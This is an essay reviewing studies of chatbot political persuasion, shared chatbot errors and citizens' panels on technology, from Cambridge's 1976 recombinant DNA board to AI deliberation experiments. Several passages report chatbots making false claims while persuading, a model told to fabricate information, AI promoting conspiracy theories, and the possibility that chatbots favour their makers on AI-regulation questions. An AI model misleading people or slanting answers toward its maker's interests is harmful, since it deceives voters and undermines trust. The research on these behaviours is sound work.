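In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much chatbots can change people's political views when told to persuade them. Each of 76,977 British adults chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which had been instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the position the chatbot argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

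The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories and to appeal to people's moral values. The most effective set, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

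Training could make a model more persuasive too. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, a second model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, the same as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a large AI company.

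The same methods usually made the chatbots less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims per conversation, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

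The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Perhaps the models made false claims because they had to produce so many claims that they ran out of accurate ones. A campaign that cared only about winning would have no reason to add falsehoods and little reason to remove them.

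### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

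| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing longer replies more quickly. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. This suggests the gap would be smaller in spoken debate, where long replies take time to deliver, but the researchers tested only text.

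Participants were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones, so voters can't be relied on to filter out a chatbot's errors.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. A single conversation in January would therefore hardly affect a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign might. Nobody in the study talked to the AI about an issue every week for a year, as a regular chatbot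 user could.

### Experiments during real campaigns

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with an AI model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

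These shifts seldom changed anyone's vote. About one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, said Rand, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. If 15% of American voters had such a conversation and one in 25 of them switched, that would be 0.6% of the electorate, and even this assumes that every chatbot argued for the same candidate. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal *Nature*'s press release. By contrast, a voter who asks ChatGPT a question normally gets an answer from a model that nobody has told to campaign.

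Chatbots may sway voters more on ballot measures than on candidates. The researchers also tested a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects there reached double digits. Most people already have a firm opinion of Trump, but few have one about psychedelics or a 25-megawatt limit on data centres.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

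The same ability can correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported an experiment in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

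A 20% fall would take someone from 80 out of 100 to 64, so she would still think the theory more likely true than false. But the effect lasted much better than the changes in policy opinions. This may be because someone who learns what is wrong with her evidence has a specific fact to remember, whereas support for a policy depends on many considerations and may change again with the next argument. The thousandfold water error is more like the evidence for a conspiracy theory than a policy opinion. A chatbot might permanently correct the Ohio voter's figure and her neighbour's, though he would still vote no because of the noise.

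Chatbots can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people were not inherently better at resisting an AI that misled them than one that informed them. However, a later correction reversed the damage, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But such an instruction isn't a complete safeguard, because Lin and colleagues also told their election chatbots to stick to facts, and those chatbots still made some false claims.

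### Shared errors and shared corrections

When many voters rely on a few chatbots, the accuracy of the majority depends partly on whether the chatbots make the same mistakes. Suppose 55% of a large electorate would answer a factual question correctly on their own, but 15% of voters, drawn evenly from both sides, ask a chatbot and believe the answer. These voters divide equally among three chatbots, each of which is wrong 34% of the time. The majority will then be wrong only if all three chatbots are wrong. That happens about 4% of the time if they err independently, but 34% of the time if they always err together.

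Now suppose only 45% of voters would have been right without chatbots. The chatbots can correct the majority only if all three are right, which happens about 29% of the time if their errors are independent and 66% of the time if they are always right or wrong together. Chatbots that share errors are therefore more likely than independent ones to mislead a public that is mostly right, but also more likely to correct one that is mostly wrong.

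The two newspapers in Slovic's study reported deaths in almost the same proportions, and chatbots are likely to share errors too, because their makers train them on much of the same text. If the thousandfold figure from the first edition of Hao's book appears more often in that text than its correction, several models could repeat the error. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Vargiu and Nai also note that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models, though not necessarily the same claims.

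The Scottish results suggest that chatbots can also differ a great deal. ChatGPT's error rate implies about 35 wrong answers out of 75, and Grok's about seven. Even if ChatGPT made all of Grok's errors, it made about 28 that Grok did not.

Researchers could learn more from a test like this by comparing errors question by question. If the two services erred independently, about three of Grok's seven errors should fall on questions that ChatGPT also got wrong. If all seven did, and the wrong answers matched, the two services would probably be drawing on the same bad source. Repeating the questions after someone publishes a correction would show how quickly each service corrects its answers. Researchers could also have a random half of voters use chatbots to study a ballot measure, then check whether chatbot use reduced the number of mistakes or only made the mistakes more similar.

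### Questions that affect the companies

When a voter asks a chatbot whether the law should require safety tests for AI, the company that made the chatbot has a stake in the answer, because it would have to carry out the tests. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Their experiments can't show whether this happens with AI policy, because they told the models which side to take. The Scottish test can't show it either, because its questions were about constituencies.

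Existing methods could test whether chatbots favour their makers. According to Anchor Change, Anthropic has published a way to measure political even-handedness using thousands of paired requests from opposing political positions, and OpenAI has done similar work. Independent researchers could ask each chatbot for the best case for and against outside testing of AI models, then for the best case for and against outside testing of aircraft. If a chatbot made a weaker case for testing AI models than for testing aircraft, it might be favouring its maker, or the case for testing AI might really be weaker.

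Comparing rival companies' chatbots would help separate these explanations, since OpenAI and Anthropic have links to opposing campaign networks. If ChatGPT argued better against a testing law and Anthropic's Claude argued better for it, the companies' interests would be a more likely cause than the strength of the arguments. A voter can try a crude version of this test by asking both chatbots the same question and looking further if they disagree. Agreement wouldn't show that their answer is right, since both may have learned it from the same text.

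## Citizens' panels, from recombinant DNA to AI

A voter in a town of 5,000 has little reason to spend an evening reading an environmental report, because her vote will almost never decide anything. A *citizens' panel* gives a small group of ordinary people a reason to read it. They study the evidence, question experts, discuss what they have learned and make recommendations. Suppose the town lets a panel of nine, including her, decide whether to allow a data centre. If the other eight are each equally likely to vote either way, they will split four to four about 27% of the time, and her vote will decide. With the same $10,000 stake as before, her vote is worth about $2,700 to her instead of $2.

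A panel gives power to people who are willing to learn, while an epistocracy gives it to people who already know more. Fifty years ago, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel like this whether scientists should be allowed to do research that some of them thought might start an epidemic. Biologists have since found out how dangerous the research was, so we can check the panel's judgement.

### Why Cambridge halted the research

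*Recombinant DNA* research joins genes from one organism to the DNA of another, often inside a bacterium that copies them. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing the technique worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics, and then escape. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this work, ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge.

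*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how several Harvard biologists objected to the plan on safety grounds. Harvard had advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section, but the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, found out from a local weekly. He had long enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

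According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci told the scientists at a hearing in June to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. But he also asked the sensible question of why Harvard wanted to do this work in one of the country's most crowded cities instead of in a P4 laboratory somewhere remote.

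On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the pause by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports, and then by another 30 days.

### The review board

The council also asked for a board to study the risk. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a board of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he thought few people who understood the subject still had an open mind. He also decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

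He appointed nine residents instead, though some later accounts give seven or eight. They included the city's health commissioner, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital and two former city councillors. Another member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted more public control of the research. None of them had done biological research, but a group with two doctors and two former politicians was not a cross-section of the city. The manager had picked them himself, so he could have chosen people likely to give the answer he wanted.

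The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In December it unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. The board argued in its report that scientists should not decide by themselves how to balance the risks and benefits. Its members also noted that they had never worried about the universities losing grants or staff, as a board of scientists might have.

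The council adopted the board's recommendations in February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Universities had to train their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, check laboratory workers' gut bacteria for anything that had escaped, and report unusual illnesses. Their safety committees had to include someone from the community. The ordinance banned P4 experiments and set up a city committee to inspect laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

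Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, as saying that its members had "exercised sober judgement". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Mayor Vellucci voted for the ordinance after losing his fight for a ban. The board probably helped to turn a 5–4 split into a unanimous vote, though Vellucci may have had other reasons to join the majority once he knew he had lost.

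### The scientists' own meeting

Scientists had already tried to settle the question themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg had the final say over the invitations and that most participants were leading molecular biologists. The 16 journalists who attended had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

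The meeting lasted three and a half days. On the last night, the organisers wrote a statement saying that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. The participants argued over it the next morning and approved it by a show of hands at lunchtime, with four or five against. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, voted against it. So did Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its final wording. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day.

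The participants knew far more about genes than anyone on the Cambridge board, but not necessarily more about epidemics. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked the members of one working group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. The Cambridge board had at least one specialist in infectious disease.

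The scientists also had a personal interest in the outcome. Strict rules could stop their own experiments, which might have made them too lenient, but they also feared outside control. On the third evening a panel of lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could reach an agreement themselves. Science for the People had sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The organisers also left out the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses of the technology were still speculative.

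### What scientists later learned about the risk

Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Both had organised Asilomar and so had a reason to defend it, but they concede that the people who saw no danger at the time were right. The Asilomar participants and the Cambridge board had therefore overestimated the risk.

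The board's mistake wasn't independent of the scientists', because the board started from the NIH's rules, which were largely based on Asilomar. Nobody had much evidence about what the new organisms would do, and asking laypeople as well as scientists couldn't supply it. Some of the error may have been avoidable, since Anderson and a colleague presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass on its new genes. But participants had too little time to absorb this, and scientists dismissed the danger only after another conference in 1977.

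A precaution can be worth taking even if the harm never happens, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if your house never burns down. Suppose the seven-month pause cost the universities $5 million and an epidemic would have cost $10 billion. The pause was then worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an epidemic by more than 1 in 2,000, and in 1976 nobody could rule that out. The precautions were also easy to undo, whereas nobody could have recalled a new disease. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978.

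The city's rules did hinder some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that Cambridge prohibited experiments that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, partly because of the rules and partly because Harvard hadn't finished building its own.

Cambridge's rules didn't drive the industry away. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site, and one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle" had "been fought" there. Neighbouring Somerville had no rules, but its officials refused to give another company a permit and considered banning the research. According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Most of the city's appeal probably came from Harvard and MIT, which Biogen's advisers considered essential, so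 the rules may only have made a good location slightly better. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the rules, the oversight committee lost too many members to function, and Biogen negotiated with the city to revive them.

### How a deliberative poll works

A city manager who picks nine people can always face the accusation that he picked the result. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll* to avoid this, by choosing participants at random and measuring how their opinions change. It usually works like this:

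1. The organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite people from it to take part. They usually pay participants, so that people who are busy or uninterested in politics come too.
2. Participants receive a briefing with the main facts and the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group that includes people from opposing sides checks it first.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator makes sure that everyone can speak but doesn't push the group to agree.
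4. Each group chooses questions to ask a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again in private, and the organisers compare the results.

A careful study also gives both surveys to a control group that doesn't take part. If support for a law rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 in the control group, the news may explain 5 of the 12 points and the deliberation may explain the other 7.

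Random selection avoids much of the self-selection that biased the "GM Nation?" questionnaires, but not all of it, because people can turn down the invitation. Someone who gives up a weekend to discuss AI is probably more curious about it than someone of the same age who votes for the same party but declines.

South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to finish them, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% of the 471 participants chose to finish the reactors and 40.5% chose to stop. The government followed their advice. On a quiz of eight factual questions, the participants' average score rose from about three to six.

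The participants learned a lot, but learning may not have changed the balance of opinion much. Among people who already had a view in the first survey, 57% wanted to finish the reactors, close to the final 59.5%. Most of the change came from undecided people making up their minds, though some people may have switched in both directions. The exercise cost around $4 million, or almost $9,000 per participant. That is a lot for a survey but very little compared with the price of a reactor.

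Learning about a technology can also make people more worried, as it did in the closed groups of "GM Nation?". That is a reason to trust the method, since a process that always increased support for a technology would look like marketing.

### Panels on AI

In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll for Meta. In online groups, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries said AI had had a positive effect. Most participants would also accept chatbots that behaved like humans, or that used past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

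These conditions are useful to a designer, and a poll only on whether people "support" humanlike chatbots would have missed them. But Meta hadn't promised to follow the results, and the discussion covered how chatbots should behave, not whether outsiders should test Meta's models before release. The participants could answer their question well and still have no say over the decisions that mattered most.

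The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and Anthropic tried a different method in 2023. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's. Saffron Huang and colleagues turned the most widely supported ones into a public constitution, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

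About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on giving objective information and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and race, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution, but it added a principle about disability rights from the project when it trained Claude 3.

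That is a small effect on a real product, but it is more than most public consultations about AI have had. This exercise was closer to a survey than to the Cambridge board, though, because participants had no briefing and didn't question experts. We therefore can't learn from it whether deliberation corrects mistaken beliefs about AI.

Governments have also held more traditional panels, with less effect. Belgium chose 60 people by lot to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. They presented their conclusions to the government. These could inform later policy but came too late to influence the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, because EU negotiators had already agreed on its main contents in December 2023.

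In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, in the same week as the government's AI Safety Summit. Its 11 members attended public events alongside the summit, questioned speakers and made recommendations, including a global body to govern AI in which citizens would have a voice. Ministers and company leaders met separately and had no duty to respond to the recommendations.

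Small citizens' panels can't show what the public would think if it were better informed. Even with perfectly random selection, a vote among 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a vote among 11 has a margin of about 30. The members' reasons may be more useful than their vote counts. If members repeatedly raise an objection that officials hadn't considered, it is worth knowing about whether six of them share it or eight.

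### AI agents that speak for people

A panel can include only a tiny share of the public, because everyone on it has to give up time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews someone about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, another AI, the "Policy Writer", revises a draft of the policy.

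The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which the agents, representing invented people, wrote rules for governing large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Because agreement is rarely that easy in real politics, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection and personal ownership of data.

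The researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each invented person wanted. Suppose Maria wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each priority. The differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15 points add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so her similarity score is 100 − 20 = 80. Maria might have scored 80 even if her agent had said nothing, so a high score alone doesn't show that the agent influenced the result. They therefore gave agents randomly chosen instructions in 5,947 discussions and checked which instructions raised the score.

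Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later. Whether they relied on logic or on personal stories made no clear difference. Among five AI models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

In a real policy discussion, someone who had a better model or knew how to instruct it could therefore get more say than others. Giving everyone the same model would remove the first advantage, but the agents might then all make the same factual mistakes. And if everyone learned that stubborn agents do better, participants could compete to have the least cooperative agent in a discussion designed to find agreement.

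In the last experiment, 746 American adults tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1.

According to the paper, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, and the table shows that the other two are less favourable. The first two columns are in standard deviations. The last column is the second divided by the first, except for the fairness figure, which comes from the paper.

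| Measure | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Agents' lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

Participants mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one said it had been "steamrolled". In the direct discussion, participants talked to AI agents rather than other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with an ordinary citizens' panel. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred that and half preferred agents.

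The experiment also measured whether people liked the process, but not whether they learned anything or reached better decisions. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. There was no factual quiz, so it is unclear whether these changes corrected any mistakes.

Mistaken beliefs are a particular problem for this method. Suppose the Ohio voter tells her agent that the data centre will use a thousand times as much water as the town. A faithful agent will use that figure in its arguments. If another agent corrects it, the discussion may improve, but she will still believe the wrong number unless she reads what was said. On a citizens' panel she would hear the correction herself and could ask where the figure came from.

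Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss information that companies or governments can't share with the public. This could be useful for AI, since laboratories have good reason to keep some details of dangerous capabilities secret. But the people represented by the agents couldn't check whether a company had misled them, and four fifths of participants were already at least moderately worried about manipulation. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose secrets such agents might examine. They recommend using agents to extend public participation rather than replace it.

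### Who writes the briefing

Citizens on a panel know little about the subject at first, so whoever writes their briefing has a lot of influence over the result. If the briefing for a data centre panel gave only the site's maximum water use, the members might all overestimate how much it usually uses, and choosing 500 members instead of 50 wouldn't help. A briefing can also mislead by leaving out whole topics. A panel that hears only about water and electricity may never discuss whether companies should have to test their AI models.

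Letting opponents check the briefing and choose some of the experts protects well against false statements. In South Korea, supporters and opponents of the reactors both contributed to the material. Such checks protect less well against errors that both sides share, such as the overestimates at Asilomar and in Cambridge. As a further safeguard, the Cambridge board could hire its own consultants and demand reports from the universities, and it had months to follow up on the answers. A panel that meets for one weekend depends much more on what the organisers give it.

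### What happens to everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even a perfect panel leaves the rest of the public uninformed. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that once a panel's members have studied the evidence, they no longer think like the people they represent. Panels are meant to have this effect, but other citizens would then have to defer blindly to conclusions they might reject. She would rather use panels to start public debate than to settle it.

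Events in Cambridge support her view. In 1980, when Biogen sought permission for its laboratory, a former member of the review board spoke at a hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen". According to Scheffler, she said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" and that industry was once again approaching "an uninformed population". She had helped the city reach a careful decision four years earlier, but that process had done little to inform her neighbours.

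One could reply that voters already rely on parties, newspapers and friends, and that a panel of people like themselves, with nothing to gain from persuading them, may be a better guide than any of these. In Oregon, panels of 20 to 24 randomly chosen voters have each studied a ballot measure for several days and written a one-page statement of the key facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to voters. John Gastil and colleagues tested the statement on a 2010 measure to lengthen some prison sentences, and found that people who read it knew more about the measure and were much less likely to support it. The measure still passed, perhaps because many voters never read the statement.

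A page like this would have suited the data centre votes of 2026. A panel in Sunbury, Ohio, could have asked how much water the project would use, whether a local ban would lower power bills and how many permanent jobs the project would create, then sent the answers to every household. Voters would still have decided for themselves. The answers would probably not have reversed a 79% vote for a ban, but more people would have known what the ban could achieve.

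### Who has to listen

Most panels can only give advice, and politicians can praise the advice they like and ignore the rest. This is sometimes defensible, because nobody elected the panel and voters can't remove its members if the advice turns out badly. A reasonable compromise is for the government to promise beforehand that it will either follow the recommendations or explain publicly why not. The Cambridge board was also only advisory, but the council it advised had already stopped the research and had to decide when to let it start again. The universities therefore couldn't just wait for people to lose interest.

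Companies that organise panels about their own products face much less pressure. They can choose the question, hire the organisers, decide what to publish and drop the results if following them would cost too much. A company might accept the public's view on whether a chatbot should seem human but never ask whether it should delay a model that would earn billions. The companies can reply that they make many decisions about AI that no law covers, and that asking 1,500 people is better than asking nobody. That is true, provided nobody mistakes the panels for democratic control. The panels would be more credible if an independent body chose the questions and published every answer, but the company could still refuse to act on the results.

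Cambridge could fine a laboratory or shut it down, but only within the city. While its rules delayed work there, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, did some of his gene experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre. An AI company that disliked a city's rules could rent computers elsewhere without its researchers having to travel.
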